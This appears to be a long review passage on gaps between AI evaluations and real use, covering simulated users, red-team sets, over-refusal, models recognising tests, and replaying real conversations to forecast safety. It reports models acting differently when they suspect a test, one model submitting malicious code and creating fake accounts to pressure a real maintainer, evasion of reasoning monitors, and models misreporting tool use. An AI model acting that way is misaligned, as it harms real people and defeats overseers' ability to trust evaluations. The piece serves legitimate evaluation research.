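*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones. The researchers took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had every simulated user pursue the same goals as the real users. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests and reacted to replies. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, with a score of zero meaning no difference.

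Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest simulated users differed from real users by 0.246 for coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 for writing (UserLM). UserLM had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Simulated users were fairly good at imitating what people ask for and the background they give, but much worse at imitating how they communicate.

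Some of this gap may come from differences between the assistants. The real users talked to older OpenAI models, while the simulated ones talked to a recent Qwen model, and different replies prompt different reactions. Those differences probably can't explain why the simulated users varied so much, since they all talked to the same assistant.

Among the general-purpose models that Mehri and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users, so Naous and colleagues' earlier conclusion that better assistants make worse simulated users doesn't hold in general. Larger models were not reliably closer to real users, since only two model families improved consistently with size.

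More realistic simulated users can still be useful in training. Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant on conversations with different simulated users, and 283 people compared the results. The copy trained with a model that had learned from WildChat users won 58% of comparisons with the original assistant, while the copy trained with a model that merely played a user won 51%, which is no better than chance.

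### What clean questions can show

Clean questions test a model's ability separately from everything else that affects a conversation. If a model gives a poor answer to the man with the murmur, it may not know enough about hearts, or it may have lacked the crucial fact. The exam question supplies that fact, which rules out the second explanation. In their review, Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmarks measure only the ability in question and control for other skills the task requires. The Oxford trial also relied on clean questions: because the models did well with the full scenarios, the researchers could conclude that most of the failures arose when people used the models.

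Clean questions are also easier to score. In the review, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with the right answer. Exact matching takes little effort and applies the same standard to every model. An open conversation usually needs a human or another model to judge it, and Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the quality of conversations higher than the people who had taken part in them did.

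Realistic conversation seems to matter less when a task has a definite answer. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user met 12.9% more of the checklist items for creative writing than the one trained with a role-playing model, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. This result concerns training, and does not show that a model's mathematics score predicts how well people do with its help. In ChatBench, people using GPT-4o did significantly worse at mathematics than GPT-4o did alone.

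A high score on clean questions is evidence that a model can solve a kind of problem when it has the facts. Such scores can also be used to compare two models on this ability. They don't show how often users will get a correct answer, or how much difference they will notice between two models.

Developers can use simulated users to test whether a model copes with facts that arrive over several messages, and to find faults cheaply. They need to test with real people to estimate how often the model will succeed with them. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

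## Red-team prompts and real harmful requests

Red-team testers want to know whether a model can be made to misbehave at all, so their prompts don't need to resemble typical users' messages. If one prompt in 10,000 gets a model to encourage self-harm, the developer has found a failure to work on. It hardly matters whether a user has sent that prompt yet, as long as someone could.

How often the model misbehaves in use depends on how often people send messages that trigger the failure. The failure rate on a red-team set doesn't measure this, because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause failures. They could double the rate without changing the model by dropping prompts that it handles well.

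OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI also tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 91% of the replies met its standard. It chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

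### A rare kind of request

Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, and 0.05% of them, or 500, come from people at risk of suicide. The model fails on 9% of the red-team prompts about suicide. The number of failures in use is:

failures = messages × prevalence × failure rate on real messages of this kind

The red-team test doesn't supply the last term. The table shows three possibilities, all of them consistent with the same test result.

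| Real messages from people at risk | Failure rate | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as the test prompts | 9% | 45 |
| One in ten as hard, the rest failing 1% of the time | 1.8% | 9 |
| Less direct than the test prompts, and harder to recognise | 20% | 100 |

A random sample of traffic has the opposite weakness because so few of the messages are relevant. A sample of 1,000 messages would contain 0.5 relevant messages on average, and about 61% of such samples would contain none. The developer would have to go through about two million messages to collect 1,000 relevant ones.

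Developers can search for these messages with software, but false alarms become a problem. If a program recognises 90% of the 500 messages and wrongly flags only 1% of the others, it will flag 450 real cases and 9,995 harmless messages. A developer who counted every flag as real would overestimate the prevalence by a factor of about 21. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

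### Harmful messages in test sets and chat logs

Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, rely heavily on openly alarming words. They also found that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the set. Such prompts can still expose a serious failure when a model complies, but refusals are harder to interpret because the model may have understood the harm, reacted to the words, or recognised that it was being tested.

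Harmful messages in real logs are often less obvious. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 10,166 opening messages that people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an early chatbot. The researchers judged 7.10% of them toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages, and another tool, Perspective, caught 2.7%.

Lin and colleagues explain that social media users tend to post their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a friendly-looking request can have a toxic purpose. The same type of detector caught 68.7% of toxic messages when they trained it on part of ToxicChat, and 37.2% when they trained it on six older collections combined. Text written for other people was therefore a poor substitute for messages to a chatbot, but the writers' purposes differed as well as their audiences.

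Detectors also disagree about what counts as harmful. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* applied two detectors to 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. A word list for insults, threats and pressure on the assistant flagged 31,755 messages, and OpenAI's harassment and hate labels also flagged only 10% of these. Together, the word list and OpenAI's full set of labels flagged 4.96% of user messages. After checking samples from a narrower group of flags, the researchers estimated that 0.90% of messages contained actual mistreatment of the assistant.

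Of the flagged messages, 37.4% were exact copies of earlier ones, and one widely shared prompt appeared 191 times. Repetition in a test set can therefore be realistic, but it is a problem when testing what a model can be made to do, because 50 versions of one request reveal little more than one. In real traffic, each copy is another chance for the model to fail, so an estimate of how often it fails should count every copy.

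The share of messages flagged as harmful also varies between chat logs. Yan and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat. Within ShareChat, the rate ranged from 1.3% for Perplexity to 4.0% for Grok. ShareChat's users chose which conversations to publish and probably held back embarrassing ones, whereas WildChat's users were anonymous.

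These rates are more useful for comparing logs than for estimating the amount of harmful traffic. By Lin and colleagues' figures, the 2023 moderation tool would have flagged about 1% of the Vicuna messages, while human readers flagged 7%. A rate measured for one model also may not apply to another. In the LMSYS conversations, the share containing harassment ranged from 0.54% to 7.21% depending on the model, mostly because some models attracted more hostile users from the first message.

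### How people in distress write

Some of the most serious failures involve no hostile user. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) gave five models 2,046 messages from mental-health datasets. Several models responded fairly reliably when people said outright that they were in crisis, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. A test that uses only explicit statements would therefore make a model look safer than it is.

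Indirect messages are also hard for people to interpret. When four experts sorted 206 of the messages by type of crisis, they agreed only moderately. Some of the messages were written to other people, on support forums or in counselling, and others came from synthetic conversations. People may tell a chatbot the same things more bluntly, or leave more out.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker, Slingshot AI, employs four of the six authors. One user explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk, and later used only the code. A separate program that scanned messages for risk missed the coded message, but Ash interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources. A tester would be unlikely to invent this message, and a single-prompt test couldn't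 include it because its meaning depends on an earlier explanation.

Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash on four published test sets. On 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash produced harmful content 6.2% of the time. The researchers then examined 20,000 conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. Software flagged 800 for possible suicide or self-injury risk. The separate safety program had already caught 456 of these, and psychologists read the other 344. They confirmed the risk in 80 and found that Ash had offered crisis resources in all but three of those.

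These numbers don't show that the test exaggerated the danger. The test counted harmful content on several subjects, while the audit counted failures to give crisis resources to people at risk. The test also left out the additional safeguards that protect Ash's users.

As a further check, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones the software had flagged. Six contained suicide or self-injury content, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The software had flagged 11 of the 600, so counting its flags alone would have nearly doubled the apparent prevalence.

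When a sample of n cases contains no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n, which is 0.5% for 600 conversations. But only six of the 600 people were at risk, and zero failures in six cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 46% among people at risk. Although the random sample gives a good estimate of how rare these conversations are, it gives a very poor estimate of how well the model handles them. Developers need many more difficult cases to measure that, and the quickest way to get them is to write prompts for the purpose.

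### CAREBench and the language of children

Children are especially hard to represent in a test, since researchers can't easily collect their private messages and adults may imitate them badly. For *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 prompts covering 12 kinds of risk to children. In four of these kinds, the user is a child who may be in distress or too attached to a chatbot. In the other eight, the user may be trying to harm a child.

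Language models generated the prompts. For those from child users, the researchers varied the age, register, emotion and style of communication. Some are long and confiding, while others are a few disconnected lines. Many are in lower case, with spellings such as "ur" and "alot". In one, a user grieving over a chatbot that changed after an update begins, "i miss the way you used to respond".

A clinical psychologist reviewed the prompts about severe mental illness and about using a chatbot as a therapist. The psychologist rated the language very realistic for a young person in 73% of the prompts and the situation very plausible in 88%. The models that generated the prompts may have been better at inventing believable situations than at wording them as a teenager would. The researchers revised the prompts the psychologist had flagged. A practitioner at a child advocacy centre also checked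 whether prompts in other categories could plausibly have come from an offender or a child at risk.

This is a more careful check than asking whether a prompt looks informal, but it relies on a few adults' judgement. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not base the prompts on real usage. A stronger check would be to mix the test prompts with real messages from young people who had agreed to share them, and see whether specialists could tell which were real.

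The seven models' failure rates ranged from 2.3% of the prompts (Claude Fable 5) to 58.0% (GPT-5.4). Every prompt describes a risky situation, so these rates don't measure the share of all child users that a model fails. The results also don't show that children's language caused the failures. To test that, researchers would have to give the models the same situation in a child's words and in an adult's.

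Every prompt in CAREBench also calls for the model to refuse, calm things down or point the user to help. A program that answered all 500 with a one-sentence refusal got an acceptable rating 99.9% of the time. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model is too cautious, and the paper recommends using it alongside tests that can.

### Harmless messages that models refuse

A model that refuses requests for containing alarming words will also refuse people with good reason to use them. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a list of common scam techniques to find out whether their parents have been scammed. Victims may also need to ask about scams, and it's hard to do that without mentioning them.

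XSTest is a hand-written collection that includes harmless prompts with alarming words. In an experiment from *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), these prompts drew refusals 59% of the time, compared with 8% for ordinary harmless prompts. The two groups came from different collections, so they may have differed in more than vocabulary.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested how much a single word affects refusals. They took harmless prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. Eight open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, answered each version ten times. The synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most two points, so the effect didn't come simply from rewording the prompt or asking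 again.

The 28 points apply to prompts that the model had already refused, and larger commercial models may react less strongly to single words. But even a low rate of mistaken refusals can affect many people, because harmless messages with alarming words are probably much more common than harmful requests. Suppose a million messages include 500 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones with similar vocabulary. A model that helps with 9% of the harmful requests and refuses 5% of the harmless ones makes 45 mistakes of the first kind and 500 of the second. Helping with the harmful requests may well be more serious, but a developer who tests only harmful prompts won't find the mistaken refusals.

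Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety tests should control for vocabulary. Test designers can do this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that uses the same words, as XSTest does with some of its prompts. A model that reacts only to the words will get one of the two wrong.

The harmless prompts also need to be as short as users' messages. The person worried about their parents gave a reason, but many users would type only "common scam techniques", which leaves the purpose unclear. If testers always include an innocent reason, they may underestimate how often the model refuses people who don't give one.

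## Models that recognise a test by its wording

A test prompt can also affect a model's behaviour by revealing that it is a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would with users, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also behave worse if it concludes that no real person can be hurt.

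Recognising a test makes the measurement wrong only if the model also acts differently as a result. Researchers have mostly measured recognition, which is easier than measuring changes in behaviour.

### Measuring recognition

Researchers usually show a model the transcript of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. They ask several such questions, and the transcript's score is the share to which the model answers that it came from a test. They then calculate AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

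Suppose a model gives three test transcripts scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and two real ones scores of 0.4 and 0. Pairing each test transcript with each real one gives six pairs. The test transcript scores higher in all except the pair 0.2 and 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Questions that mention testing may raise all the scores. If every score in the example rose by 0.2, the order would stay the same and so would the AUROC. But a rule that called everything above 0.5 a test would get three transcripts right instead of four, because one of the real ones would score 0.6. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC for this reason. AUROC doesn't help if the questions raise some transcripts' scores more than others'.

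Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise a test in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best of nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human score as about 0.92.

EvalDetectBench has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well with GPT-4.1 and asked every model the same five. Li and colleagues later chose up to five questions for each model separately, which raised scores by up to 0.08. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6).

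The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Anthropic's result may partly reflect size, since Haiku is its small model and Opus a large one. All 12 models came out between April 2025 and March 2026, so current models may well score higher.

Some of the labels are debatable. Twenty of the transcripts labelled real are based on prompts from red-team exercises at Anthropic, so a model that recognised these as tests would lose points.

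### What gives a test away

The user's wording is only one possible clue to a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues note in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) that Needham and colleagues also identified tools for submitting an answer, testing vocabulary and unusually formal exchanges as clues. One transcript in EvalDetectBench asks for a spreadsheet of profits and losses and mentions that someone will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 classified the request as real work, reasoning that people review real work too.

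For *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs. One in each pair imitated an AI researcher, with technical terms, long sentences and citations, and the other imitated an ordinary user. They attached the paragraphs to programming questions and asked several models whether they were in a test or in real use. The researcher's style raised the share of "test" answers by 13 to 27 percentage points.

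This was an extreme version of a researcher's style, since few test writers cite papers when they ask for code. Ordinary test prompts would probably have a smaller effect.

Baek and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Models that were told they were deployed still answered "test" 15% to 55% of the time. The researchers conclude that models may have an innate evaluation awareness that such a statement doesn't remove. But the models had to choose between two answers, so some of the "test" answers may have been guesses. The "test" answers were also correct, because all the prompts were test material and GPT-5 had written the paragraphs in both styles. Measuring how often models mistake real use for a test would require real users' messages.

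The replies in a transcript also provide clues about whether it comes from a test. Li and colleagues had six models score coding conversations with those same six models for how much they looked like real use. Every conversation was real, but which model had written the replies still explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores (a measure of how widely they differ). All six models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use.

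To check whether the users of different models had asked for different things, the researchers cut each conversation down to the user's first message and the first reply, then replaced that reply with one written by the judging model. The share of variance explained fell from 2.8% to 1.0%, so the style of the replies was the main cause. The order of the models also reversed, and without Claude's replies, the messages users had sent to Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most like tests. The effect of reply style is a problem for deployment simulation, in which a new model continues conversations that contain another model's replies.

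These results don't show that users' wording hardly matters. The users were all real people who wanted help with code, so there was little reason for some of their messages to look much more like tests than others. The 11.25% describes only differences among real conversations. To measure how much users' wording helps distinguish real conversations from tests, researchers would have to show models only the user's messages from each.

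### Layout or purpose?

Devbunova came close to this by building a collection of prompts without replies. It crosses the purpose of a prompt with its layout:

| | From a test | From real use |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark layout** | Benchmark questions | Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| **Free-form text** | Opening lines of test dialogues | Users' messages as written |

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had open models classify these prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622, compared with 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts. One version of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is about chance. It had apparently been recognising the layout of benchmark questions, since it also labelled nearly all the rewritten user messages as tests.

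Calling those messages tests is a reasonable mistake, because hardly anyone who wants help writes out four answer options. The opening line of a test dialogue may contain no sign of its purpose, so some of the low scores reflect missing information in the prompts. The models were also fairly small, mostly with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and stronger ones might use subtler clues.

Developers can easily change a question's layout. Removing the lettered options and answer instructions from a benchmark question would remove the clue that these models relied on most. But the question could still be recognisable by its subject or completeness, as the exam question about the heart murmur would be.

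### Reading a model's internal activity

Asking a model whether it is in a test may influence the answer. Researchers can instead examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They usually train a probe to separate test prompts from real ones. A probe is a simple formula that weights these numbers and adds them up.

Nguyen and colleagues used probes on Llama-3.3-70B to identify test prompts and reached an AUROC of up to 0.829. The probe they studied most closely scored 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so the probe was not just picking up these features. They also applied it to four sets of prompts designed to test for deception, and it classified 37% to 100% of the prompts as tests, depending on the set.

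A probe can exploit layout as well as length and special characters. Devbunova trained a probe on a smaller Llama model in the usual way, with benchmark questions as tests and chat messages as real use. The probe classified 94.5% of real messages as tests when they were laid out like benchmark questions. When she had the real messages rewritten in a formal academic tone but kept them as free-form text, it classified almost none of them as tests.

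The probe's results don't show that the model itself ignores style, because the probe was trained on examples that differed so clearly in layout that style wasn't needed to tell them apart. The second result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the effect of the researcher's style in the experiment by Baek and colleagues.

A probe trained on all four groups of prompts, where layout no longer predicted the right answer, misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted messages. The activations therefore contain information about more than layout. But the training and test prompts came from the same collections, so the probe may have learned to recognise those collections rather than tests in general.

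*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares the internal signal with what models write. In six open models, a probe separated benchmark prompts from WildChat messages with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The strength of the internal signal correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether an output showed awareness, though a strong correlation would have been hard to find because so few outputs did.

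Developers can also use probes to disguise tests. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrites a test prompt seven times in the style of real use, and a probe selects the version that looks most real. If the probe responds mainly to layout, the selected version may still contain other clues that it is a test. Rewriting can also change the prompt's meaning, as it did with the customer messages in Zhang and Yu's experiment. The model might then behave differently because of the new meaning, not because it no longer recognises a test.

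### Recognising a test and acting on it

To test whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers must keep the request the same and change only what the model is told about the situation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) did this with four models and six languages by adding a note before each prompt. A note describing the conversation as a formal safety evaluation shifted behaviour by 13.8 on harmful requests and 3.9 on benign ones, compared with a note describing ordinary deployment. A note saying that responses were being logged to improve the product had much smaller effects, 2.5 and 0.4. The models therefore responded to the idea of a safety test, not just to being observed.

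Nayan and colleagues got a more puzzling result when they tested 35 open models with 200 harmful requests. The table shows how often the models complied on average.

| Added to the request | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

Both statements, the one about a grader and the one about a real person, made the models more cautious. If the models had simply behaved better in tests, the statements should have had opposite effects. Perhaps any remark that suggests the answer matters makes models more cautious. An experiment that tried only the statement about a grader would have looked like good evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test.

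Nayan and colleagues used a technique called steering, which changes a model's activations without adding any words to the prompt. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards its activation pattern for tests or its pattern for real use. This changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering in random directions did not reproduce the effect. This is the best evidence here that an internal signal of testing can cause a change in behaviour. But the model complied with more harmful requests when steered towards tests and fewer when steered towards real use, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that behaves well only when tested.

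A model's skill at recognising tests doesn't show how much its behaviour will change. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models, and only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly related. The models that were best at identifying test transcripts were the least affected by how a harmful request was framed.

### Tests of late 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. Mythos 5 had stated in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated, but they were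 real.

For their October 2026 report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated versions of such an exercise and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did.

This looks like a large improvement, but the newer models also recognised the test more often. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be being tested, and later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models would behave better in a situation they believed was real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness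 of the test explains the improvement. Looking only at runs where a newer model didn't mention a test wouldn't settle the question, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful on the real internet, in which case 32% overstates how often it would attack there. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks were outside the task's limits even in a simulation. They also recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real, since Mythos 5 said this about people who were real.

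In another experiment, the researchers resumed the July exercise in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. As they added evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it kept attacking in every run, even with 16 edits. A model's statements about its situation can therefore be a poor guide to how it will act. This is a weakness of every measure that relies on asking the model, including those scored with AUROC.

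More natural wording would probably not have disguised these exercises, because Mythos 5 examined security certificates and network settings to work out whether it had reached the real GitHub. For agents with tools, a realistic environment may matter more than the language of the request.

How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. But according to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the document describing the model and its safety tests) shows that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

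OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also reports increased signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If models can keep thoughts about being tested out of their written reasoning, they could mention tests less often in future without recognising fewer of them.

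## Testing models on real users' messages

A developer that already runs a chatbot has a large supply of real messages from its users. Before releasing a new model, it can test the model on some of these messages and grade the replies, instead of guessing how users write.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call deployment simulation, at OpenAI. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

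### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Other models search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and grade them for known kinds. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast for that misbehaviour.
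5. After release, the developer grades the new model's replies to real users in the same way and compares the rates.

Suppose a user asked about a lease, got an answer, and then wrote "ok but can they keep the deposit". The simulation keeps all three messages and replaces only the reply that came next. It therefore includes follow-ups, which single-question tests leave out. A random sample also has roughly the same mix of prompts as the traffic it came from, so the developer doesn't have to sort prompts by type and reweight them.

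### Forecasts and results

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content and lying about the use of tools. They compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. When the rate of a type of banned content changed at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 behaviours, including those the difficult prompts didn't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

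The simulation correctly predicted 12 of the 13 larger changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had produced any in response to those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the difficult prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight.

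The difficult prompts were also real users' messages, which OpenAI had chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Since both tests used real users' wording, that wording can't explain the simulation's advantage. A more likely reason is that the simulation also included ordinary messages, in their usual proportions.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test because the researchers fixed them before looking at the results, although they had revised them after the model's release. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

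| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. This behavior more than tripled, although the simulation had predicted that it would almost disappear. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

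Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. These included 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but only 3 of the other 9, and a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change. The overall score depended heavily on a few common behaviours, and the simulation would have come out slightly ahead if fabricated facts had been excluded from the score.

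The simulation's estimates for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than those based on the difficult prompts for six of nine types of banned content. This result is barely significant, and the researchers corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of 1.5-fold across the releases. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Some error is unavoidable for rare behaviours. A behaviour that occurs in 4 of every 100,000 replies would appear about eight times in 200,000 conversations, but it could easily appear five or twelve times by chance.

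The simulation can also uncover behaviours that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before that release. But calculator hacking was fairly common and the only new behaviour they know of from this period, so the result provides little evidence about how many rarer behaviours the search would miss.

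### Why some forecasts were wrong

A forecast can be wrong because people write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one. It can also be wrong because the simulation doesn't run the model exactly as the real service does, for example if a search tool returns different results.

To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. Users had written these messages to the same model that was being tested, so any difference from the real rate came from the simulated conditions. The researchers also compared this replay with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations. Both replays used the same simulated conditions, so any difference between them came from the conversations.

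Suppose the old conversations give a rate of 10 per 100,000, the new ones give 12, and the real rate is 36. The change in conversations then accounts for a 1.2-fold error and the simulated conditions for a 3-fold error, which multiply to 3.6. If one error had raised the estimate and the other had lowered it, they would have partly cancelled out.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors arose because the test conditions differed from those of the real service. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software that ran the model, which they have since corrected. If the test had reproduced the real service perfectly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

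This suggests that recent messages are a reasonable guide to what users will write over the next few months. Wording could still have a large effect on a model's behaviour, since both sets of messages came from ChatGPT users and probably resemble each other much more than they resemble exam questions. The sets also differed in subject, and the conversations contained replies from different models, so the 2.5-fold error can't be attributed to wording alone. The error still matters, because a developer who expected 10 failures could get 25.

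Developers could measure the effect of wording alone by having test writers reword a sample of the users' messages without changing the facts, then replaying both versions under the same conditions.

### Recognising the simulation

A model is much less likely to recognise a test built from replayed conversations than a conventional one. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. OpenAI reports that it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

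The judge's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork, so their messages resembled those of testers.

The comparison favours the simulation because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations and might notice the unfamiliar style of the replies. The conventional tests also didn't include OpenAI's difficult prompts, which come from real users and may be just as hard to recognise.

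### Agents and their tools

Replaying messages is harder when the model can change files or send requests over a network. The developer can't let an untested model act on live systems, since it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. But if simulated tools don't respond realistically, the model may behave differently than it would in real use.

Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. The imitating model could view the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past responses from the same tools, and read from network services without changing anything.

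The researchers then gave a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was produced without these aids and 49.5% of the time when it was produced with all of them, about what guessing would produce. But the judge and the imitator were both based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger judge might detect more differences. The sample also included only sessions for which the researchers had the complete code.

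### Public conversations as a substitute

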